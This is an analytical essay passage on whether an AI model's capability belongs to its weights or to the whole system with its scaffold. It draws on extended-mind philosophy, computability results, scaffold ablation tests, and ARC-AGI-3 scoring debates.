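Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inward, who walks to 51st Street because his notebook gives that address. Two runs of the same weights can differ in this way if one has a file explaining how to run a project's tests and the other has a file with the wrong command. On the weights view, exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities. Clark and Chalmers would not dispute that, but would say that narrow facts leave out much of what guides behavior.

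In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers consider an objection that closely resembles the weights view. Real thinking, on this objection, may consist only of what a person can bring to any situation, a portable core they call the "Naked Mind". They have some sympathy for this and agree that the brain is a proper object of study by itself. But they think portability appeals to us because it brings reliability. An engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt can count on it much as he counts on his memory, which also fails at times, such as when he is asleep or drunk.

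Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke against this approach. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. The nerves that drive a muscle are connected to it but are not part of it. They argue that we need an account of what makes a process cognitive before we can know what belongs to a mind. They propose that cognition involves content that does not depend on convention. The written word "dog" means dogs only because people use it that way, while a thought about dogs needs no such agreement. Otto's notebook contains only conventional content.

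In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark replies with a thought experiment about Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages for them to read later. The words on those pages have conventional meanings, yet we would readily call the store part of a Martian's memory. Adams and Aizawa also doubt that one science could cover both brains and tools, because they work so differently. Clark expects the processes inside a brain to differ from one another just as much.

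In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred) and Maher give a different reply that is more useful for AI systems. They deny that anyone sensible argues in the way the joke suggests. On their account, the claim was that Otto's body and the notebook together make up a third thing, which has the belief, and not that the notebook becomes part of Otto's brain. Similarly, the spinning balls in a steam engine's governor are not part of the valve they control, but the balls and the valve are both parts of the governor. On the system view, weights and scaffold likewise make up something that can do the task, so a defender need not say that the scaffold is part of the weights.

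Adams and Maher accept that close connection is not enough. A bungee jumper and his cord move as one system, but none of his thinking takes place in the cord. They require the whole system to take responsibility for what it represents, through a kind of self-criticism. This is a condition for having a mind, and we can say whether a system can repair software without settling whether it meets that condition. The question about conventional content is also less relevant to software repair, since the tokens a network reads and writes are conventional symbols on both sides of the boundary.

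The objection is still right that we need to separate the parts of a process from things that merely help it along. Pizza gives chess players energy during a game, but it is not part of the game the way the board is. Adams and Maher's arithmetic examples suggest how to draw the line. Someone who writes "2 + 2 = 4" has usually worked out the answer first and uses the paper only to record it, whereas someone who multiplies two eight-digit numbers by hand uses the positions of the digits on the page to get the answer. By this standard, a to-do list that the scaffold returns to the model at the next step is part of how the system solves the task, while a log saved for engineers to read later is only a record.

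Memory files are the closest thing an AI agent has to Otto's notebook, as *Agentic Large Language Models* also observes. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and accepts them without checking. They are less sure whether he must also have consciously endorsed each entry in the past. Clark concludes that a book at home fails these conditions, and that Google on a phone does too because people don't automatically trust search results.

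Whether an agent's files meet the conditions that Otto's notebook meets depends on the scaffold. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) distinguishes how fast an agent can reach its memory from whether the loop is built to consult and trust it. Reading a short file is quick compared with a step of reasoning, so slow access is rarely the problem. If the scaffold puts the file into every prompt, the model never acts without it. If the model has to decide to open the file, the condition of regular use is met only as far as the model has a habit of opening it. Developers also have good reason to train models to be suspicious of text in files, because an attacker can plant instructions there. The better this training works, the less the file resembles Otto's notebook, which he trusts automatically. Notes that the agent wrote in earlier sessions are more likely to meet the last condition, which is tentative,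 than instructions that somebody else put in the folder.

There is a good case for counting a file of the agent's own notes as part of the system that has the ability if the scaffold always loads it, and a weak one for counting a web page that the agent finds once. A benchmark that starts every task in an empty folder removes those notes without changing the weights, so it tests a different system from an agent that has kept its notes through six months of use in an office.

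### A boundary that moves

Another argument that depends on reliability comes from Harding and Sharadin, philosophers who draw the boundary around the weights but regard that choice as largely a convention. They give a rule for choosing the boundary well, which they call the fixed-point perspective. It makes sense to treat a feature of the scaffolding as part of the model to the extent that testers hold that feature constant across all evaluations. They conclude that when scaffolding becomes especially complex, for example by chaining many calls to a language model, it seems appropriate to say that it alters the architecture and creates a new model.

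Harding and Sharadin don't give enough support for the step from constant to complex. A complex scaffold may still be one of dozens that testers try, in which case it isn't constant. The rule also gives an odd result in the invented case where a July scaffold raised a score from 20% to 55%. In July the scaffold would be a background condition. If every tester adopted it by December and stopped using anything else, it would become part of the model, although neither the weights nor the scaffold had changed. Harding and Sharadin can accept this because they never claimed that the boundary was natural, but it is harder to accept for someone who wants to locate capability in the weights.

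Chain-of-thought began as a prompting method, and its history shows how much can cross the boundary between the model and the rest of the system. In 2022, researchers found that models solved more problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps before answering. Harding and Sharadin treat this kind of prompting as a background condition, but they also remark that it had become ubiquitous in evaluation by 2024, when they were writing. By their own rule, a prompt that everybody uses comes close to counting as part of the model.

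Companies had begun to treat capability as a property of the whole system in their announcements. When Google launched Gemini, it reported 90.04% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Zaharia and colleagues explain that this score came from a procedure that sampled 32 chains of reasoning and took the most common answer if enough of them agreed. With five worked examples in the prompt and no such procedure, Gemini scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Whether Gemini beat GPT-4's published score therefore depended on whether the sampling procedure counted as part of Gemini.

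Developers then trained models to use the method. They had a model attempt many problems with checkable answers, and adjusted its weights to make the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it sold as a single model. The model reasoned at length before answering, even when the prompt didn't tell it to.

A model's output might have looked much the same in 2022 and 2024, with a series of steps and then an answer. The steps came from a prompt, which is part of the scaffold, in 2022 and from the weights in 2024. On the weights view, the older model already had whatever ability the prompt brought out, and training produced a new model that used the method unprompted. That explanation is consistent, but the system view offers a shorter one, in which one part of a working system took over a job from another part.

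The developers of LaMDA, Toolformer and AlphaGeometry, three early systems that Zaharia and colleagues mention, also included tool calls in training. Zaharia and colleagues also describe DSPy, a program that tunes a chain of model calls to score well on a chosen measure. It can do this by rewriting instructions, choosing examples for the prompt, or updating the weights. For an engineer using DSPy, whether the improvement came from the model or the scaffold is an implementation detail. Capabilities move from systems into models regularly enough that CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation*, a policy report from a research center at Georgetown University, recommends watching the researchers who spread compound systems for early signs of what later frontier models will do.

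### Training a model inside its vendor's scaffold

Training can also fit the weights to a particular scaffold. A company that sells both a model and a coding agent can run the model many thousands of times inside that agent, score the results, and adjust the weights to make runs like the successful ones more likely. The weights then adapt to the agent's tool names, its format for edits, and the point at which it shortens old history.

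Clark and Chalmers give a similar example from nature. Fish swim as efficiently as they do partly because they exploit swirls in the water, including ones they make with their own tails, so their muscles alone can't explain their speed. Clark and Chalmers think human brains develop in the same way around language and writing, which surround people from birth. Outside aids like these are hard to dismiss as optional, because the inner part of the system developed around them.

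Anthropic can train Claude within its own coding agent, Claude Code, and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest this may explain a pattern they found on a public leaderboard that runs the same models in more than one scaffold. Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. They call the explanation speculative because they cannot tell from their data whether the cause is joint training or simply a good scaffold. If the explanation is right, they expect new Claude models to get better in Claude Code and perhaps worse in scaffolds from companies that have no control over the weights.

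This makes it hard to design a neutral test. Suppose one company trains model A in its own scaffold and another trains model B in its own. Model A solves 70% of tasks in its own scaffold and 55% in B's, while model B solves 68% in its own and 50% in A's. A then leads by 20 points if both models are tested in A's scaffold, B leads by 13 if both are tested in B's, and A leads by 2 if each is tested in its own. An evaluator might look for a third scaffold that neither company built, but it will probably resemble one company's scaffold more than the other's, and part of the measured difference between the models will come from that resemblance.

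Gundlach and colleagues recommend choosing the scaffold according to the purpose of the test. To predict ordinary use, a tester should fix the scaffold that people will actually run. To find the most an AI system can do, a tester should try several scaffolds and keep the best score. A supporter of the weights view would also estimate C the second way, and joint training does not make that estimate meaningless. But because of joint training, the best scaffold for a model may be one that only its vendor has, in which case every outside estimate will be too low.

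It also weakens the argument from theft, which was one of the better reasons for attributing nearly all capability to the weights. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if a company tailors its weights and scaffold to each other, a thief needs both to get full performance. If the scaffold works well with any model, a leaked scaffold can improve many models. They note that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026, and that scaffold security gets far less attention than weight security.

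### Whether scaffolds are temporary

A supporter of the weights view can also cite the history of chain-of-thought as evidence. If a general method proves useful, developers train it into the next model, and users stop needing the scaffold that supplied it. Models now reason without the prompts they once needed to do so. On this view, scaffolds make up for what current weights cannot yet do unaided, and the number of such tasks keeps falling.

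Opinions differ on whether better models will make scaffolds less important. Zaharia and colleagues predicted in 2024 that compound systems would remain the best way to get results even as models improved. Gundlach and colleagues consider the possibility that stronger models will design whatever tools they need on the spot, but they think it more likely that scaffolds will stay as important or become more so. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes developers moving work out of the weights and into stored memory, written skills and the harness, where people can inspect and reuse it. Work could be moving in both directions, because a method that helps with every task is worth training into the weights, while a fact about one customer's project is easier to keep in a file.

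Some parts of the scaffold cannot move into the model's weights. Training cannot teach a model what is in a file that somebody wrote this morning, or whether a test passes on a machine where it has never been run. A better model may predict the test result correctly more often, but running the test gives a different kind of evidence. When a method does move into weights, those weights are new, and the old ones still depend on their scaffold as much as before. The prediction that scaffolds will fade therefore does not settle whether capability belongs to the weights or to the whole system before that happens.

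The best recent evidence for the prediction comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. By contrast, AlphaGeometry, a leading example for Zaharia and colleagues, needed a language model and a purpose-built symbolic engine to solve competition problems in geometry alone. Nobody seems to have had to design a separate procedure for each of OpenAI's problems, which strongly supports the claim that newer models need less help from people.

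The number of prompts counts what a person typed, so it is a much better measure of human help than of help from software. A single prompt could start one long chain of reasoning, a loop that runs calculations and revises drafts, or hundreds of parallel attempts with a grader to choose among them. If each attempt had a 1% chance of solving a problem, 200 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one solution.

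Outsiders can infer a little about the scaffold from the published results. The Xena Project's November 2026 post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* reports that about 45% of the papers came with machine-checkable proof code. If the model could run the checker as it worked, its scaffold included a tool for verifying formal proofs. If the code was written afterward, the checker may have played no part in finding the proofs. There were nearly two manuscripts per problem, so at least some problems produced more than one finished manuscript. The selection was imperfect, since OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

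These clues don't show how many times the core function ran for each problem, or what happened between the prompt and the manuscript. An outsider would need the number of calls and tokens, the list of tools and the rule for selecting results, or else the weights and a plain loop to run them in. Until then, Harding and Sharadin's rule awkwardly gives outsiders and OpenAI's engineers different answers about what solved the problems. If OpenAI always runs the model inside the same hidden machinery, the rule counts that machinery as part of the model for outsiders, who can't change it, but as scaffold for the engineers, who can switch it off.

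## When the scaffold, not the model, solves the task

Weights capability, C, depends on which scaffolds the set S contains. A language model that plays chess badly can beat grandmasters if its scaffold sends each position to a chess engine, a program that searches for the best move and plays better than any human. The scaffold writes the engine's move into the prompt with an instruction to repeat it, so the model only has to copy a few characters. If S includes this scaffold, the weights count as capable of grandmaster-level chess, and so do any other weights that can copy a move. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test for trying reveals the engine's role only if the tester changes the position in the prompt and leaves the engine's suggestion unchanged.

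Other chess scaffolds do much less. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a chess competition, illegal moves accounted for 78% of losses by Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of Google's smaller models. If a scaffold rejects illegal moves, the model still has to find a good one. Most people would allow that scaffold and exclude the engine, but it is hard to state a rule that separates them.

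### Why a ban on outside solvers is not enough

A rule that banned outside solvers and allowed only prompts and memory would exclude almost nothing, as results in theoretical computer science show. These results concern Turing machines, simple mathematical models of computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape by following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape, and a system that can do the same is called Turing-complete.

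Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, made Flan-U-PaLM 540B simulate a universal Turing machine without changing the model's weights. An external memory held the tape, the current position on it, and one prompt for each of the machine's 15 states. At every step, the scaffold fetched the current prompt, inserted the symbol at the current position and called the model. A few lines of pattern-matching code then used the model's output to write a symbol, move one square and select the next prompt. The machine uses two symbols, and one state ignores the symbol, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the right output each time, which completed the proof.

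The result assumes unlimited memory and a model that always gives the same output for the same prompt. Schuurmans kept the pattern matching simple so that the computing power would not come from the scaffold's code. But the model also does very little. Each prompt spells out two possible lines, and the model picks one according to whether the symbol is a 1. Even this took careful wording, and Schuurmans could not get the model to handle "if-then-else" reliably. The prompts contain the machine's rules and the tape contains the program, so somebody would have to write a chess engine onto the tape to make this system play chess.

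Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini later conceded in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) that the pattern-matching code had weakened the result, and they did without it. They found a single system prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of another universal system. The scaffold only had to append each output to a growing text while the model read through that text from the beginning.

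Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single finite transformer (the type of network behind current language models) can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input. They constructed this transformer by hand, so the theorem does not cover any trained model. They also assume exact arithmetic, attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions, and a chain of thought as long as the computation needs.

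In the proof, the prompt encodes a program written in a tiny instruction set, with commands such as "move left on tape A" and "write 1". The transformer executes the commands one by one and records its progress in its chain of thought. Qiu and colleagues point out that a finite prompt cannot list the answers to infinitely many inputs, but the prompt in their proof does contain the whole algorithm for computing them. A prompt that made the transformer play grandmaster chess this way would be a chess engine written in that instruction set.

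Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that proofs like this one describe a family of ever larger models, because they let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the length of the computation. A deployed model has a fixed window. For fixed models, they find that computing power depends heavily on how the scaffold manages the context. If it keeps replacing old text with a summary of limited length, the system has only a fixed amount of memory and cannot, for example, check the addition of arbitrarily long binary numbers. If it appends each output to the end of the text and moves the window along, the usable memory grows in proportion to the input. If it can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer is. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, similarly prove that a single transformer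 with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, while an agent with separate memory and execution modules can simulate any Turing machine. These differences appear only when the input or the intermediate text outgrows the window, so they matter little for a short chess game.

The model does not even need to be trained. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) froze networks with random weights. They then trained a pair of smaller networks to translate a universal system's symbols into inputs for which the random network happened to produce the right outputs, and to translate those outputs back. Above a certain size, random networks could follow all 1,857 of the system's rules. They conclude that training adds no computing power but improves "programmability", which is how easily someone can find a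 prompt that produces the behavior they want. But the translating networks learned from all 1,857 rules, so the experiment moved the training from the model into the scaffold.

If the scaffold can be any program, "some scaffold exists in which the model does X" is true for every task X that a computer can do. This was about as true of Flan-U-PaLM in 2023 as it is of the strongest models in 2026, so it can't be used to compare them. Limiting inference makes the claim somewhat more informative. In Schuurmans's first construction, every machine step requires a call to a model with 540 billion parameters, so a chess program that needed a billion steps per move would need a billion calls. But a scaffold that runs an ordinary chess engine would stay within almost any limit on tokens alone, because it uses hardly any.

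### What chain of thought adds

Work on chain of thought gives more useful results because it measures how much a modest scaffold contributes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) allow only a loop that feeds each output token back to the model, with no external memory and no program in the prompt. They ask which problems some transformer could solve with a given number of intermediate steps.

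| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | What transformers can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About log n | At most, problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

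One example is deciding whether a traveler can get from one airport to another using a given list of one-way flights. Transformers with no intermediate steps, or only log n of them, cannot solve this for lists of every length n, but about n² steps are enough. The impossibility result relies on unproved conjectures that certain classes of problems differ, and the positive results assume a slightly idealized transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of parallel stages, so work that has to happen in sequence needs extra passes. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), even a small increase in the number of steps makes new problems solvable.

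In Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, the weights supply the procedure and the loop provides time and a place to write, whereas in Schuurmans's and Qiu's constructions, the weights carry out a procedure supplied by the prompt or the tape. The source of the procedure is a better basis for admitting a scaffold than a list of banned tools. When a model solves the flight problem by writing out which airports it has reached so far, it makes sense to credit the weights, even though they would fail without the loop. However, Merrill and Sabharwal allow different weights for each problem, so their theorem does not show that any particular trained model has learned the procedure.

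### Repeated attempts and the checker

Repeated sampling is harder to classify. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts and a perfect checker identifies any correct answer, the chance of solving the task in 300 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^300, or about 95%. Without the checker, a user who picked one of the 300 attempts at random would be right 1% of the time. Almost all of the system's success therefore seems to come from the checker.

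The model narrows the search far more than the checker does, as a comparison with UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's random-token program, shows. If the only correct answer is 50 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM has one chance in 10^250 of producing it, while the model has one chance in 100. The model has therefore narrowed the search by a factor of 10^248, and the checker narrows it by the remaining factor of 100.

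The split is very different for multiple-choice questions with four options. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and ten random guesses with a perfect checker succeed 94% of the time. A model that is right on 30% of its attempts would reach 97%. Nearly all of the credit for both scores belongs to the checker, which picks out a correct answer whenever one of the ten attempts contains it. Anyone reporting a score from repeated attempts should therefore include the score for random guessing with the same checker and number of attempts.

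A checker can also reveal the answer one token at a time, if it confirms each correct token as soon as it appears instead of checking only complete answers. With such a checker, UNIFORM would need an average of 100,000 tries per token, or 5 million for the whole answer. That is feasible, but it would be absurd to conclude that a random token generator can solve the problem.

The source of the checker also matters. A program that checks formal proofs works for any theorem, including ones nobody has proved. A checker that uses an answer key works only on tasks somebody has already solved. Software tests lie in between, because a programmer may have written them before anyone understood the bug or after fixing it. If the model checks its own attempts without outside help, its weights get the credit for checking too.

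Real checkers make mistakes, and these matter most when p, the model's chance of answering correctly on a single attempt, is small. If a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, and p is 1%, it accepts about as many wrong answers as right ones. The first answer it accepts is then correct only about half the time, however many attempts the model gets.

### Five tests of a scaffold

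One way to test whether a scaffold supplies the solution is to replace the model with a much weaker one. If the score hardly changes, the scaffold is probably doing the difficult part. A similar issue arises in the philosophy of mind, where some have argued that a computation has meaning only relative to an observer, so that even a waterfall could count as playing chess under a suitable interpretation. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, replies that any procedure for translating chess positions into waterfalls and back would almost certainly solve the chess problem itself. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) restates this as a conjecture that, for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good program with similar computing requirements that does not. Likewise, a scaffold that chooses the chess moves itself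 would play just as well with a far weaker model copying them out.

A stable score can also mean that the task was easy for both models, so the tester needs to run the weak model in a plain scaffold too. A large drop may mean only that the weak model could not write a tool request in the required format. UNIFORM would fail even in the chess-engine scaffold because it cannot copy a move. The replacement therefore has to be weak at the task but able to follow instructions.

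Another test removes parts of the scaffold one at a time to find which ones the result depends on. A part can be necessary without helping to solve the task. Removing the tool that submits the final answer, for example, would bring any score to zero. Also, if two parts catch the same errors, removing either one has little effect, so the tester may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing parts in pairs helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

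Testing on new tasks reveals whether a scaffold was fitted to the old ones. For instance, a harness that replays a person's recorded moves in a video game stops working when the level changes. A scaffold that uses a chess engine would pass this test on any new chess position, so the tester also has to try other domains, where the engine would fail. However, a scaffold can be specific to one domain without solving the task. A clear drawing of the board doesn't help with a tax return, but excluding it from a chess test would be harsh.

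Comparing the human instructions with the solution, in both length and detail, can help show whether the scaffold solved the task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to that model. On tasks including translation and mathematical reasoning, strong scores after the initial training on text were often possible only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes, but after later training less than a kilobyte was enough. A kilobyte is far too small to hold a bilingual dictionary, so a model that translates well with such a short program must have most of what it needs in its weights.

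Even short instructions can supply much of the solution to a task. "Ask the chess engine" is only four words, so any measure of the instructions' length has to include the software they call on. In mathematics, one sentence containing the key idea may provide most of what a ten-page proof needs. Long instructions may still leave the model to solve the task, as when a company gives it 200 pages of facts about its products.

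Finally, the tester can ask whether the model could have written the scaffold itself. If it could, the human who wrote it saved time but supplied nothing the model couldn't have produced. Lou and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash write its own scaffold and improve it over a few rounds, using feedback from the games. The scaffold blocked every illegal move in 145 text games and let the model outperform the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro. They then had it write a program that could play without a language model. On 16 single-player games, this program earned a higher average reward than Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.2-High.

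A tester who swapped models only during play would find that the model contributed nothing to that program. That is true of the play, but it ignores who wrote the code, so swapping models at the writing stage would be fairer. The "could have written" test also has a weakness, since a model that can program could easily install a free chess engine and write a few lines to call it. Its scaffold would pass, though the skill at chess came from the engine's developers. The test also raises the original problem again, because Lou and colleagues needed a scaffold with rounds of feedback to get the code written. Testers should at least count the compute used to write the scaffold toward the inference budget.

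### The tests applied to a timetable

Imagine a model that has to make university timetables. Each problem consists of 400 classes and a pile of emails from lecturers, with requests such as "not before ten, unless it's the lab". The scaffold has three main parts. A 900-word guide explains how to turn requests into formal constraints, a publicly available solver searches for a timetable that satisfies them, and a checker flags any email for which the model has written no constraint. In a plain loop, the model solves 6 of 100 problems. With the full scaffold, it solves 80. Suppose the five tests give these results:

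| Change to the full setup | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Much weaker model | 31 |
| Much weaker model, with the constraints already written out | 94 |
| Original model, with the constraints already written out | 95 |
| No solver | 12 |
| No guide | 73 |
| No checker | 76 |
| Neither guide nor checker | 44 |
| Another university's timetables | 78 |
| Nurses' shifts at a hospital | 59 |
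| A scaffold that the model wrote itself | 71 |

The weaker model does much worse, so this scaffold is unlike the one with the chess engine. But the two models are almost equal when somebody else has written out the constraints, so the original model's advantage must come from reading the emails, while the solver does the searching. Removing the solver lowers the score to 12, which fits this explanation. The guide and the checker partly replace each other, since removing either one lowers the score by no more than 7 problems, but removing both lowers it by 36.

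The scaffold works almost as well at another university and fairly well for nurses' shifts, so its author has not fitted it closely to the original problems. It should not be excluded from a test of scheduling just because it would be useless for writing a history essay.

Length alone is a misleading measure of how much of the task a scaffold solves. If each class can go in any of 30 rooms at any of 40 times, specifying a complete timetable takes about 10 bits per class, or roughly 500 bytes. At about 5,400 bytes, the guide could in principle contain the whole solution ten times over. But it mentions no class, room or lecturer, and the same text serves all 100 problems, so it plainly doesn't contain the solution. The real concern is the solver, which the scaffold can call with a single line.

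When the model writes its own scaffold, it solves 71 problems, so it did not need most of the human author's help. But it installs the same public solver, and the search methods still come from that solver's developers.

This evidence supports crediting the weights with turning lecturers' requests into constraints, but gives much weaker support for crediting them with constructing timetables. The same scaffold is therefore admissible when assessing the first ability and doubtful when assessing the second. The weights may still deserve some credit for constructing timetables, because the model solves 12 problems without the solver and can write the code that calls it.

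Scaffolds can be more or less admissible, and none of the five tests has a natural cutoff. A tester can avoid choosing one by reporting C for a series of larger and larger sets of scaffolds. Enlarging S never lowers C, because every scaffold in the smaller set is still available. In this example, the best scores found would be 6 with the plain loop, 12 with the guide and checker added, and 80 with the solver added too. Someone who regards the solver as no different from a pocket calculator can use the 80, and someone who wants to know how well the model itself searches for a timetable can use the 12.

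## ARC-AGI-3: how one benchmark changed where it drew the line

Benchmark organizers must decide which scaffolds to allow before they can publish any score. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles people find easy, decided this twice for the same games. In March it allowed only a minimal loop around each model. In September it added a second official score, from a scaffold that keeps more of what the model has already worked out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the minimal loop and 99.9% with the second scaffold.

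### The games and the score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and, depending on the game, can press one of five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a container, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Later levels combine the mechanics introduced in earlier ones.

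Ten members of the public tried each game, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them solved completely. The score compares the number of moves an AI agent makes with the number a fairly good human player needed. If the human needed h moves to finish a level and the agent took a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, apart from a small, capped bonus for beating the human. An agent that takes 20 moves where the human needed 10 scores 25%. Only moves in the game count, so the time a model spends reasoning doesn't lower its score.

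Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches the human for three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. If it took twice as many moves as the human on those three levels, it would score 10%.

The foundation published 25 of the games, uses another 55 (the semi-private set) for official scores, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. Scores from different sets are not comparable, and it isn't clear which set is harder. At launch the foundation described the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. In the official loop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which fits the earlier description.

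### Why the foundation excluded scaffolds

The foundation announced in March that its official leaderboard would not use a harness. Some software still had to send each model the grid and a short prompt and pass the chosen move to the game, so the foundation in effect limited S, the set of admissible scaffolds, to a single minimal one. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest semi-private score at launch, 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok-4.20 at 0.10%.

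The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a scaffold for it. It worried about two kinds of overfitting. One is task-specific overfitting, in which someone builds an agent using knowledge of the same games it will later be tested on. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a harness that replays human moves, so any model would "solve" the games with it. By the foundation's account, the harness scores 100% on the public games, though ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what seems to be the same program at 95.3%.

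Domain-specific overfitting is broader. A designer who has never seen a particular game can still raise scores on ARC-AGI-3, without improving performance on anything else, by writing strategies for this type of game into the prompt or choosing tools that suit it. The foundation argued that a future general intelligence would not need such help, since human testers had solved the games the first time they saw them, without training, advice or tools.

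The foundation also had some experimental evidence. Researchers at Duke University, with access to only three of the public games, built a harness that let the model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves instead of rereading everything. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many moves as people needed. The foundation then tried the harness on the other public games. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% in the plain loop and 97.1% in the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% in both.

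The foundation concluded that the test's format was not limiting models, because a model with the right strategy could win through the same text interface. It also concluded that results from specially engineered harnesses are a poor measure of progress, because success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

TR87 supports the first conclusion, although BP35 leaves open whether the format causes trouble in other games. But TR87 fits poorly with the second conclusion, because the Duke researchers' harness carried over to it even though it was not one of the three games they had worked with. The harness did not carry over to BP35. The community leaderboard lists an agent by the same researchers, which also searches game logs with code, at 50.2% on the full public set. This score is self-reported, but it suggests partial transfer. The experiment was a good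 reason to test harnesses on hidden games, but a weaker reason to exclude them altogether.

### What the minimal loop threw away

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. It attributed the failures to the models. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second level because it still believed this. GPT-5.5 often came up with the right idea but never committed to it, and went back to considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize called this a failure to compress observations into a theory.

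OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) suggested another cause for much of this kind of confusion. After every move, the official loop discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its visible reply. A model might spend several pages working out that a key rotates an object and that this decides which side gets painted, then reply with little more than the name of the key. On the next turn, it could see which key it had pressed but not why. Unless it had stated its conclusions in the visible reply, it had to work them out again.

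The loop also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids. An agent that needed 60 moves to finish the first two levels could reach the third with no record of how the game began.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and Codex: retained reasoning, which gives the model its earlier private reasoning on every turn, and compaction, which summarizes old history instead of dropping it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens, largely because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

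OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and it reported only the combined effect of the two settings. But the fall in tokens rules out one common explanation for a scaffold's success, that it lets the model do more work. In the notation P(w, s, b), s changed, w stayed the same, and the system used less of b.

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguished harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, from general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He considered it fair to test models with these general settings, even if they differed between companies, as long as the foundation reported the settings and costs clearly.

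The scores do not support the headline's claim. Sol scored 38.3% on the public set, while the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored shortly before is an official result, which means it comes from the semi-private set. The two models' official scores may not be comparable either, because it is disputed whether the foundation tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

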